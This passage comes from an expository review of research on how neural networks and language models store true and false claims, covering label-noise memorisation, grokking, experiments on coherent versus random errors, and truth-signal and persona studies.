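A transformer may also be able to recover the link between a fact and a speaker without carrying it forward, because attention lets it look back at the original claim. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found signs of this in a simpler task. They gave nine open-weight models evidence about a biased coin, then showed them new tosses to see how firmly each model held its estimate. For an ideal reasoner, an estimate based on 64 tosses should carry as much weight as 64 new ones. The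 models' estimates carried as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed every outcome, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The researchers conclude that the models retain an answer without the evidence for it, and work out its weight again from the text. A model could recover the link between a fact and a speaker in the same way, but these figures suggest it would do so unreliably.

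### Evidence from language models

Researchers have found belief states in large language models, though mostly with artificial text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities for the hidden states from the activations, with peak $R^2$ values (the share of variation explained) between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced one set of probabilities with another inside the network, its predictions shifted to match. The probe scores may somewhat overstate how well the models track the hidden states, since the probes also scored surprisingly well on letter strings with little or no long-range structure for most kinds of process. Each string also came from a single process, so the study couldn't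 show whether a model would represent two processes separately. The researchers leave factored processes to future work.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote normal-looking documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, switching between them according to a hidden Markov chain. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on these documents learned to track the hidden state. A probe identified the active state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made. The probe's $R^2$ was 0.49, but a network trained on text with the same eight directions and no ordering between them reached 0.41, so most of the score came from recognising the current state rather than learning how states follow one another. The experiment shows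 that a network can track a planted variable amid everything else in natural-looking text, but because it planted only one, it can't distinguish a joint representation from a factored one.

The evidence is even more limited for the hidden variables of real language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for groups of features arranged like the belief states in small networks. Only one candidate passed both the prediction and intervention tests, and the paper calls it an open question whether such structures exist for abstract properties such as the mode of discourse.

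In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) looked directly for separate representations. Their method rotates a network's activation space and divides it into perpendicular subspaces that are as independent as possible, merging any two that remain strongly related. In GPT-2 Small, they changed one piece of information at a time and measured how concentrated its effect was in a single subspace, on a scale where 0 means evenly spread. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random division. In larger models with about 2 billion parameters, the method found separate subspaces for knowledge taken from the prompt and knowledge stored in the weights. This distinction is related to the one between a speaker's claims and the facts, though a prompt can be accurate and stored knowledge can be wrong.

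The clearest evidence against a full separation between facts and speakers comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a direction for factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B and followed it through long conversations. If the model kept facts and speakers fully separate, a change of character should not affect where answers fall along this direction. This mostly held for basic science questions. But in a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, false answers on that subject moved to the factual side and true ones moved to the non-factual side. In a staged argument about whether language models are conscious, the readings shifted back and forth as the model took each side.

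This pattern partly fits the speaker-and-fact example, in which well-known facts stay fixed and doubtful ones shift with the speaker. Before the conversations, the model answered 99% of the general questions correctly but only 78% of those about chakras. Alternatively, the direction may track what the current character would assert, which in an ordinary chat is usually the truth. In that case, the model could still represent the fact and the speaker separately, with the probe measuring a mixture of the two. The results don't settle which explanation is right, because Lampinen and colleagues measured the direction after the answer had appeared in the text and did not establish that the model uses it to choose its answers.

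## Training networks on contradictory answers

A large language model's training text contains true and false claims in unknown proportions, so it is hard to trace anything in the model's activations back to those claims. Researchers who train a small network from scratch can decide which answers are wrong, how often errors appear and whether the errors follow a rule. Many early experiments of this kind trained image classifiers on data with wrong labels.

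### Memorising random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in standard image datasets with a random one, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck". On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, several standard networks still learned to reproduce all or nearly all of the training labels. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On new images the networks did no better than chance, since the labels they had learned had no relation to the images. On the larger ImageNet dataset, a network memorised 95.2% of about a million random labels.

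When the researchers corrupted only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, but their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of corrupted labels grew. They appeared to learn whatever pattern remained and memorise the rest. Ordinary training therefore does little to keep random falsehoods out of the weights when the network sees each one many times. Switching off weight decay changed the accuracy of Inception, the main CIFAR10 network, by less than half a percentage point, and Inception could still memorise random labels with weight decay on.

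The 2026 paper *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains why this was a puzzle for classical learning theory. If the networks could effectively express only simple functions, they should have had high training error on random labels, but they didn't.

However, networks learn patterns and noise differently. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) describes a small network trained for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real images, the network consistently got some examples right and others wrong, as expected if the easy ones fitted a pattern that many images share. With random noise in place of the images, all examples were about equally hard. The paper concludes that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise later.

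They also found that when some of the training inputs were noise, a larger network was needed for the best accuracy on clean handwritten digits. They hypothesise that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the real data. They saw the same relationship with noise inputs on CIFAR10, but not when they randomised CIFAR10's labels, which resembles training on false statements more closely than adding noise inputs does.

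Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, gave networks contradictory labels for the same image. Each handwritten digit appeared once with its correct label and up to 100 more times with random ones. A network trained on this data still classified over 90% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR10, accuracy was above 85% with 10 random labels per correct one.

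Label frequencies are enough to explain this result, without assuming that networks tend to find the truth among falsehoods. About 10 of the 100 random labels are correct by chance, so each digit has about 11 correct labels and about 10 of each wrong one. A network that simply reproduced these frequencies would give the correct label a probability of only 11%, but that would still be higher than the probability of any other label. When Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong label more common than the others, accuracy stayed high until that label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

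*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for evenly spread noise. With $K$ classes and enough data, certain networks approach the best possible classifier as long as the probability of a wrong label is below $(K-1)/K$. For ten classes the limit is 90%, and in the most extreme digit experiment about 89% of the labels were wrong. The networks in these studies learn the correct answer because the errors are divided among many alternatives. The same effect later misled researchers working with text.

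### A rule and its exceptions in one network

Researchers can't tell from accuracy figures whether a network keeps memorised errors apart from the general pattern. This is easier to check in networks trained on arithmetic, because researchers sometimes know what the general solution looks like in the weights. Much of this work grew out of *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks on small arithmetic datasets. Some networks memorised their training examples but began to solve new problems only after much more training. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

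In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons to add numbers on a clock with 97 hours, where 60 + 50 gives 13. They trained it on half of the 9,409 possible sums and replaced 35% of the training answers with random numbers. Without weight decay or any similar technique, the network learned nearly all of the corrupted answers and also solved nearly all of the unseen sums.

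In the known solution to this task, each neuron's weights rise and fall like a wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. The output layer adds the waves together, so that the score for a candidate answer $q$ to the sum $m+n$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{97}\,\sigma(k)\,(m+n-q)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\sigma(k)$ is the frequency of neuron $k$. At the right answer, every cosine equals 1 and the waves reinforce one another. Elsewhere they cancel. A neuron that helps to compute the rule should therefore have wave-like weights, and Doshi and colleagues measured this with the inverse participation ratio,

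$$\text{IPR} = \left(\frac{\lVert \tilde{U} \rVert_4}{\lVert \tilde{U} \rVert_2}\right)^4$$

Here $\tilde{U}$ is the Fourier transform of a neuron's weights, which splits them into frequencies. The ratio is high when one frequency dominates and low when many contribute. In the trained network, the neurons formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low.

The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least wave-like neurons, the network stopped giving the corrupted answers but still solved the unseen sums and the uncorrupted training sums. When they started with the most wave-like neurons, the network could no longer solve unseen sums but still gave the corrupted answers.

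The second result passes the deletion test for separate stores, because the wrong answers survived the loss of the neurons that computed the rule. In this network, random falsehoods therefore occupied their own weights, as their bit counts would suggest. Storing about 1,650 wrong answers at $\log_2 97 \approx 6.6$ bits each takes roughly 10,900 bits. The network's 145,500 weights could hold about ten times as much, even at Song and Ye's low estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter.

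But each sum had only one answer in the training data, so the network never had to learn both a true and a false answer to the same question or use context to choose between them. The split may also be less clean on tasks whose general solution has a less recognisable form.

The evidence on where deeper networks store memorised errors is less direct. *Memorization in deep learning*, a 2024 survey, infers from earlier experiments that these errors collect in the last few layers, while earlier layers hold general features that label noise barely affects. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports a compatible result. Networks first trained on random labels sometimes learned a second image task better, because the first training had taught them something useful about images. In other cases they did worse, because their later layers had specialised.

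### What regularisation removes

Regularisation techniques discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Doshi and colleagues found that three common ones made the network drop the corrupted answers, though not all in the same way.

| Technique | What it does during training | Effect on the memorising neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all weights towards zero | Nearly all become wave-like neurons that help compute the rule |
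| Dropout | Switches off random neurons at each step | The same |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales each neuron's output | They remain, but the network turns down their output |

With enough weight decay, the network's accuracy on its training labels fell to about 65%, because it now gave the true answers to the sums with corrupted labels. It had first learned both the rule and the exceptions, then lost the exceptions quite suddenly. Even stronger weight decay eventually destroyed the rule as well. With batch normalisation, a network can stop giving false answers while the neurons that hold them are still there, so its outputs alone don't show whether it has lost them.

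These effects depended on the design of the network. In one-layer transformers and three-layer networks, only weight decay removed the exceptions completely. With plenty of training data, the original network corrected some of the wrong answers without any regularisation.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why weight decay favours the rule. They call any internal mechanism that maps an input to an output a circuit. Training minimises

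$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

where the first term is the prediction error, $\theta$ is the vector of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Once a circuit gives the right answers, training can reduce the first term further by making those answers more confident, which usually takes larger weights. The second term penalises large weights. An efficient circuit produces confident answers from small weights, so training strengthens it at the expense of inefficient ones.

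A memorising circuit has to change with nearly every new example, so it should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while a circuit that computes the rule already handles new examples and should stay equally efficient. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions in one-layer transformers trained on clock addition with 113 hours. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on completely random labels, and found that larger datasets required larger weights for the same confidence. In networks that had learned the rule, the weights required did not depend on dataset size.

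The two lines cross at a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. They took networks that solved the task perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same correct examples. Accuracy on the remaining sums fell to almost zero when the subset was below a certain size, and this threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay. They also predicted that some networks near the critical size might contain a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, with middling accuracy on unseen sums.

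The account is incomplete, because grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also expect language models to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, rather than a sharp division between one rule and one body of memorised answers.

By this argument, training favours answers that follow a rule, whether or not they are true. Weight decay gives a true birthplace no advantage over a false one, and a circuit for coherent falsehoods should stay as efficient as the circuit for true answers, however much data the network is trained on.

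### The same problem solved correctly and incorrectly

Krestnikov directly tested language models on coherent and random falsehoods. His study is a single-author preprint and mostly uses synthetic mathematics, but its measurements are unusually careful, partly because he has since withdrawn conclusions he drew in the first version.

In the main experiments, a program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with worked solutions. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once solved correctly and once incorrectly, and its wording did not indicate which solution would follow. In the random version, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary slip, such as $6x + 15 - 4x = 2x + 11$. In the coherent version, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$. Krestnikov trained transformers with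 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters on this text.

Researchers usually measure a network's preference for correct solutions by showing it a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution and recording how often it scores the correct one higher. Suppose a network has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, not which error went with which problem. If 12 errors are possible, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04. The correct solution then wins every comparison, as the correct label did in the digit experiment, only because the other half of the probability is split among the errors.

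Krestnikov's measure instead compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that his program could have written for that problem:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A network that only reproduces the training frequencies scores exactly 0.5, however many errors are possible. The results below are percentages, averaged over four training runs.

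| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share | Coherent errors: share, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions have an advantage of 9 points over random errors, which pair accuracy overstates as 37. The three smaller networks show no advantage on this corpus, but their very low scores don't mean that small networks favour errors. Krestnikov also trained networks on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, where the score should have been 100%. The largest scored 99.7%, but the smallest scored only 64.1% because it spread probability over wrong answers it had never seen. On a second corpus, written by a different program and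 without paired solutions, the advantage appeared from 12 million parameters upward and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

Correct solutions had no advantage over coherent errors at any size. The scores were slightly below 50% because the coherent errors were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. When both solutions to a problem had the same length, the scores were close to 50%.

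An even split is the best possible prediction for this training text, so successful learning would produce the coherent result. The 59% against random errors is harder to explain, because a network with that preference predicts its training text slightly less well than it could. Weight decay is an unlikely cause. In the standard implementation, each training step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the weight decay setting. This shrinkage was 15% per step in the run where Doshi and colleagues' network dropped its wrong answers, but at most 0.0003% in Krestnikov's main experiments.

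The measure could also account for part of the 59%. A network might learn that solutions are often wrong without learning exactly which errors the program makes. If it gave a probability of 0.50 to the correct solution, 0.35 to the possible errors and 0.15 to strings the program never writes, its share would be 0.50/0.85, or 59%. Krestnikov acknowledges that the test on error-free text does not rule out a bias in networks trained on contradictions.

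### Frequency, consistency and cross-checks

When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions, the networks usually scored the wrong solution higher. The smallest networks did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because a coherent rule allows only one wrong solution per problem.

Krestnikov trained networks with 86 million parameters on one, two or four random errors per correct solution. If the networks had simply reproduced these frequencies, the correct solutions would have had shares of 50%, 33% and 20%. The measured shares were 56%, 45% and 36%. The correct solutions lost probability as errors were added, but their advantage over the frequencies grew from 6 to 16 percentage points.

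One small comparison suggests that false rules do not have to be consistent with one another for a network to learn them. Krestnikov trained his smallest networks on text with two mutually inconsistent rules, in which wrong additions came out one too high and wrong subtractions two too low. Pair accuracy was 49%, about the same as for a single coherent system. A network can learn each rule separately, and ordinary next-token training does not require it to compare them.

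When Krestnikov added steps to the training text that checked an answer using a different kind of mathematics, pair accuracy against coherent errors rose to 71% in the smallest networks and 61% in the largest. Of all his results, this one most clearly supports the idea that true claims have an advantage because they constrain one another, although the advantage appeared only when the training text made the constraint explicit. He did not compute the share for these networks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

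He also had the main networks write their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors. The gap was similar at every size. However, a network that writes its single most probable answer also benefits when the errors are spread across many different answers, so this result can't establish a preference either.

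### Two failed tests of compression

Krestnikov began with an explanation based on minimum description length, in which random errors lose probability because they take more bits to store. He tested it with two experiments, and neither supported it.

In the first, he gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem, so the choices took more bits to store as he added rules. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten, and this rise was the central evidence in the first version of the preprint. But the share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, and it fell to 38.7% with ten. Two rules divide the wrong half of the probability between two answers, so the correct answer is more probable than either of them.

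The second experiment used a single false rule of adjustable length. To multiply $a$ by $b$, the rule gave

$$a \cdot b + T[\,|a| \bmod L\,]$$

where $T$ is a fixed list of $L$ numbers. A longer list takes more bits to store, so if networks penalised long descriptions, the correct answer should have gained probability as $L$ increased.

| Share at 86 million parameters, % | $L=1$ | $L=4$ | $L=16$ | $L=64$ |
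|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the one wrong answer in the training text | 55.6 | 60.7 | 67.2 | 71.8 |
| Against every wrong answer the rule could give | 55.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 51.3 |

The rise in the first row disappears when the score includes all the possible wrong answers, so it doesn't confirm the prediction. A network that hasn't learned a long list will guess among its entries, and each guess takes probability away from the one wrong answer being scored in that row.

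Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version: that networks penalise a false system more when its description is longer, that they assign more probability to coherent errors than to correct answers, and that the preference for correct answers over random errors appears at every size. He now treats compression as his motivation for the experiments, not as something they measured.

The shortest rule in the second experiment is an exception to Krestnikov's main finding. With $L=1$, the rule adds the same number to every product, which is about as coherent as an error can be. Yet the correct answers held 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, with answer lengths matched. Krestnikov points out that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication in each solution and leaves the rest correct, but has no further explanation. He doesn't test whether frequency could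 explain the result. If the later steps also contained multiplications, the corpus would have contained more correct products than wrong ones.

### When the selector is learnable

In another experiment, Krestnikov changed only how errors in the training text were selected from the possible ones between conditions. He used larger transformers, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and a different corpus of 500,000 texts. Each text was correct or incorrect with equal probability, and he tested the networks on problems they had not seen. For scoring, every condition with varied errors used the same list of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem.

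In the easiest condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts the wrong answer was off by, a rule that a network can learn. In harder conditions, the amount depended on the sum of two or three last digits, or on a calculation using every number in the problem, which no network learned.

| How the text chose the wrong answer (474 million parameters) | Share against all possible errors, % | Share against the chosen error alone, % |
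|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 | – |
| From every number in the problem | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| From three digits | 48.8 | 91.6 |
| From two digits | 49.2 | 88.6 |
| From one digit | 43.4 | 65.1 |
| One coherent rule | 49.9 | – |
| No wrong answers | 97.2 | – |

The same ordering held in networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer scored above 50% against random errors, about 50% against errors that followed a coherent rule, and 43 to 45% when one digit determined the error. Krestnikov concludes that the outcome depends on whether the network can predict the error, not on how many bits the error takes to describe.

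The networks still preferred the correct answer to the particular wrong answer that the digit selected, giving it 65.1% of the probability shared by the two, so the 43.4% doesn't show a preference for falsehood. Very roughly, the correct answer had 43% of the total probability, the selected error 24%, and all other errors 32%. A network that had fully learned the selector would have given half to the correct answer and half to the selected error, so learning the selector doesn't by itself explain a score below 50%. The networks may have been less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov kept only the ratios and deleted these networks' weights, so he can't tell a shift towards the false system from lower confidence in the correct answer. The two corpora also contained different problems.

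In the three-digit condition, the network learned essentially nothing about the selector. It scored 91.6% against the chosen error, and a network that had learned nothing about the selector would score about 91%. Yet the correct answer held only 48.8%, about 6 points less than with random errors. Roughly half of the fall from 54.9% to 43.4% therefore appears even when the network can't predict the selector. This may be because the one-, two- and three-digit conditions drew their errors from ten fixed amounts, while the random condition used the full list of about 17. For this reason, Krestnikov recommends comparing the three digit conditions only with one another, which gives a smaller difference of about 5 points.

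He also tested whether the results extended to ordinary text, using the Wikipedia passages with swapped names. When he used the same swaps throughout, networks scored the true passage higher in 46 to 49% of pairs, so here too they did not favor truth over a consistent falsehood. The results for random swaps can't be interpreted because too many substitutions are possible. Even in passages with only one name to replace, a network trained on unaltered text gave the true name at most 5.6% of the probability when the measure summed over about 2,800 alternatives. The evidence that truth has a modest advantage over random errors therefore comes only from mathematics. That advantage may also depend on the architecture, because a 413-million-parameter network of the older GPT-2 design scored only 51.2%, while a similar-sized network of a newer design scored 56.8%.

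### The same outputs from different weights

Krestnikov measured the probabilities that networks give to answers, but different arrangements of the weights could produce the same probabilities. A network that gives half its probability to $a(b+c) = ab + ac$ and half to $a(b+c) = ab + c$ might have two complete procedures in different weights, or one procedure that multiplies out the bracket and an added step that sometimes skips the second multiplication. The 59% against random errors doesn't show how the network stores errors either, because a network could reach it by memorising each error or by learning only a general expectation that solutions contain slips.

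Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons that compute the true rule. This test could show whether a network produces false answers through a separate procedure or by altering the true one. They ran it only on random errors, which are expected to be stored separately because they follow no rule that could be shared. The test would be more informative on coherent falsehoods, which could in principle reuse most of the computation behind true answers.

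Training on Krestnikov's main corpora also does not reward a network for developing a source variable. A correct and an incorrect solution follow the same problem equally often, so no signal computed before the solution begins could help predict which is coming. By contrast, Ravfogel and colleagues trained their network on text in which false statements tend to occur together.

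## How a truth signal forms during training

False statements may tend to appear near other false statements, an assumption that Ravfogel and colleagues call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If they do, a network that detects one can predict the text after it more accurately, so training could produce a truth signal even though nobody labels the text as true or false. The researchers built a transformer small enough to analyse in full and found that it computes such a signal from a single fact store.

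### Truthful and untruthful writers

The hypothesis simplifies an idea from *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). In that paper, Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed that language models group the writers of their training text by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that places a passage's writer in a mostly truthful group will predict true statements from that writer, even on subjects the writer never covers in the training text. They call the group's shared profile a persona. In the terms used here, a model's representation of a persona is a source variable.

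Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an instruction-following model, with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. A probe could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true before the model began writing it, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. A mismatch signal can't explain this, because the text contained no answer to compare with a stored one. But the probe may not have found a persona either. The researchers suggest that it picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. It may also have detected that the model knew little about the subject.

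Next they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the questions. On the remaining, unrelated questions, human judges rated 58% of its answers as true, up from 32%. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the figure to 7%. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement, since fine-tuning on two general question sets lowered the share of true answers. However, the correct answer in TruthfulQA is often "no", and a model could learn to answer "no" without any general notion of truth. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 31%.

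Ravfogel and colleagues looked for co-occurrence in real text using MAVEN-FACT, a corpus in which annotators labelled events by whether they had happened. Of the 71,274 events they used, 2.09% were labelled as certainly not having happened. Both events had this label in 0.090% of pairs from the same document, about twice the 0.044% expected if such events were scattered at random.

This is weak evidence about falsehoods, because the labels don't record whether the text is accurate. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. If a sentence accurately said that a storm never reached land, the landfall would therefore be labelled "certain-false". The documents are introductions to Wikipedia articles about events such as battles and hurricanes (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them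 as news articles. The check shows that reports of things that didn't happen cluster together. False claims may well cluster too, since an unreliable writer tends to make more than one, but this corpus can't confirm it.

### What one bit of truth is worth

The artificial training examples have four tokens, $x\ y\ x'\ y'$. The tokens $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as France and Germany, and $y$ and $y'$ are the attributes the text gives them, such as Paris and Berlin. Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program draws both at random from the full list of attributes. A bit $T$, which the network never sees directly, records which case occurred.

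A network that has stored the link from France to Paris can infer $T$ from the first pair. If that pair is "France Rome", the example is one of the random ones, so the attribute after "Germany" could be anything.

Suppose the network has learned every correct attribute. If it ignores $T$, the best it can do is give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$ every time. If it infers $T$, it can be certain in true examples and spread its probability evenly in false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues show that when there are many possible attributes, the average saving per example approaches

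$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are true.

When 99% of examples are true, almost all of the reduction in loss from inferring $T$ comes from the rare false ones. With 512 attributes, a network that ignores $T$ needs about 15.6 bits to encode a wrong second attribute, while one that has inferred $T$ needs 9. Averaged over all examples, inferring $T$ reduces the loss on the second attribute from about 0.17 to 0.09 bits.

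These figures assume that the two statements in an example are always either both true or both random. The incentive may be much weaker in ordinary text. If falsehoods clustered only as much as the events in MAVEN-FACT, knowing whether one statement was true would save roughly 0.0003 bits in predicting whether the next one was, compared with about 0.15 bits if the two always matched. The savings could add up over the many statements in a long document, but the incentive might still be far weaker than in this design.

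### Subtracting the stated answer from the stored one

To see how a network could compute $T$, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the transformer to one layer in which every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Each token $z$ has an input direction $e_z$ and an output direction $u_z$, and the output directions determine how likely the network thinks each next token is. Training changes only a matrix $W$, which controls what each token adds to the residual stream through attention. After training, $W$ had a clear structure, which they idealise as

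$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)} \qquad\qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

where all four coefficients are positive and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which attribute $y$ belongs. France therefore adds Paris to the output directions and subtracts France from the input directions. Paris does the reverse, subtracting Paris from the output directions and adding France to the input directions.

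A token that attends to both $x$ and $y$ receives the sum of the two:

$$W(e_x + e_y) = (\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y) + (\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x)$$

Suppose all the coefficients are 1. For "France Paris", the two France terms cancel and so do the two Paris terms, so the remainder has a squared length of 0. For "France Rome", the remainder is Italy minus France in the input directions and Paris minus Rome in the output directions. These four terms are perpendicular, so the squared length is $1+1+1+1=4$.

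This requires only the stored links from subjects to attributes and their reverses, with no list of falsehoods. The reverse links are optional. If $\alpha_2$ is 0 and the other coefficients are still 1, the squared length is 1 for a true pair and 3 for a false one.

At this stage, a linear probe still can't separate true pairs from false ones. For example, suppose "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" are the true pairs, and "France Rome" and "Italy Paris" are the false ones. Each token adds a fixed amount to any linear score, regardless of which token it is paired with. The two true pairs contain the same four tokens as the two false pairs, so the true pairs' scores add up to the same total as the false pairs' scores. No threshold can therefore separate the true pairs from the false ones.

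Normalisation, a standard step in transformers, solves this problem. In this network, it divides each vector by its length. In the simplest case, the vector at the second token consists of the token's own direction, a marker for its position, and a remainder. The first two have a combined squared length of 2. Attention averages over two tokens, which halves the remainder, so a false pair's remainder has a squared length of 1 instead of 4. The total squared length is therefore 2 for a true pair, which has no remainder, and 3 for a false one. After normalisation, the position marker has a length of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ in a true pair and $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ in a false one, so a probe that reads only the marker can distinguish true pairs from false ones.

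Normalisation also affects the next prediction. After a true first pair, the stored attribute of the second subject keeps a high score. After a false pair, the remainder makes the vector longer, so dividing by the length shrinks that score and makes the network less certain. Part of the remainder also raises the score of a wrong answer. After "France Rome Germany", for example, the idealised network gives Paris the same score as Berlin.

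The truth signal begins as a mismatch between the network's stored answer and the stated one. It then acts as a source variable, because it changes the network's confidence about a different subject.

### Memorising first, detecting later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer transformer whose attention and token vectors could also change. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the examples were true. The network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples. At that point it gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 even after a false first pair.

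The truth signal took much longer to form. A probe began to separate true pairs from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, when the network had seen about a million examples, roughly 10,000 of them false. The change was abrupt, and at around the same time the network began to lower its confidence after false pairs.

The network may learn in this order because memorising an attribute saves up to 9 bits each time it appears in a true example, while inferring $T$ saves an average of 0.08 bits per example. The network also can't compare Rome with Paris until it has stored Paris. The signal took longer to appear when a larger share of the examples was true, but it still formed when 99.9% were true.

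The fully trained network resembled the simplified one in many ways. A subject and its correct attribute had roughly opposite vectors along the main direction of variation, so they tended to cancel when attention averaged them. A linear probe worked only on the activations after normalisation. In four of five three-layer networks, the signal formed at the first attribute, and the second layer copied it to the second subject.

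When every training example was true, no signal formed in the fully trained network. A signal forms even then in the simplified network, because its fixed attention always mixes in the first pair. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the simplified network learn its attention too, it soon attended only to the current subject, because the first pair didn't help predict the next attribute, and so it had no access to an earlier mismatch. In these experiments, a network with trainable attention needed some false examples to learn to detect falsehoods, though one in a thousand was enough.

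They found the same sequence with natural language. Their sentences came from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims, such as where someone works or which language they speak. They made sentences false by replacing the attribute with another of the same kind. Each training example joined two true sentences or two false ones. Small transformers with two, five or nine layers again memorised the facts quickly, then developed a truth signal, and their predictions became less certain after false sentences. But each network learned only one type of fact, so the experiment can't show whether a signal learned from claims about workplaces would also detect false claims about languages.

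### False answers that follow a rule

In the artificial data, every false example has a new random attribute, so memorising wrong answers barely helps a network predict, and training doesn't push it to develop a second store for them. The experiments show that one fact store is enough for a network to detect random falsehoods and become less certain after them. They don't show how a network represents coherent falsehoods, which it could learn to produce as well as detect.

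Joshi and colleagues studied this question more directly with artificial arithmetic. Each line of their training text named a speaker, or "agent", and gave an equation. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, "3 op 2" would equal 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Truthful agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used them at most 20% of the time.

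They trained a four-layer transformer on this text and tested whether it could predict how agents would use an operator they never used in the training text. When the training text contained a group of agents who were always truthful, the network predicted that a new truthful agent would use the operator's true meaning and an untruthful one its false meaning. In another version, the agents who had used all the operators were each truthful on a different subset, and the network's predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful of the new agents, because the most similar agent in the training text was untruthful on that operator. The network learned a general source variable only when an agent's truthfulness on one operator indicated its truthfulness on the others.

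Joshi and colleagues also checked whether the network computed one answer or both. They trained probes on its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer.

| Answer that the probe had to predict | Probe accuracy, % | Accuracy for an unrelated operation, % |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 92 to 100 | 45 to 48 |
| The false answer | 79 to 96 | 24 to 25 |

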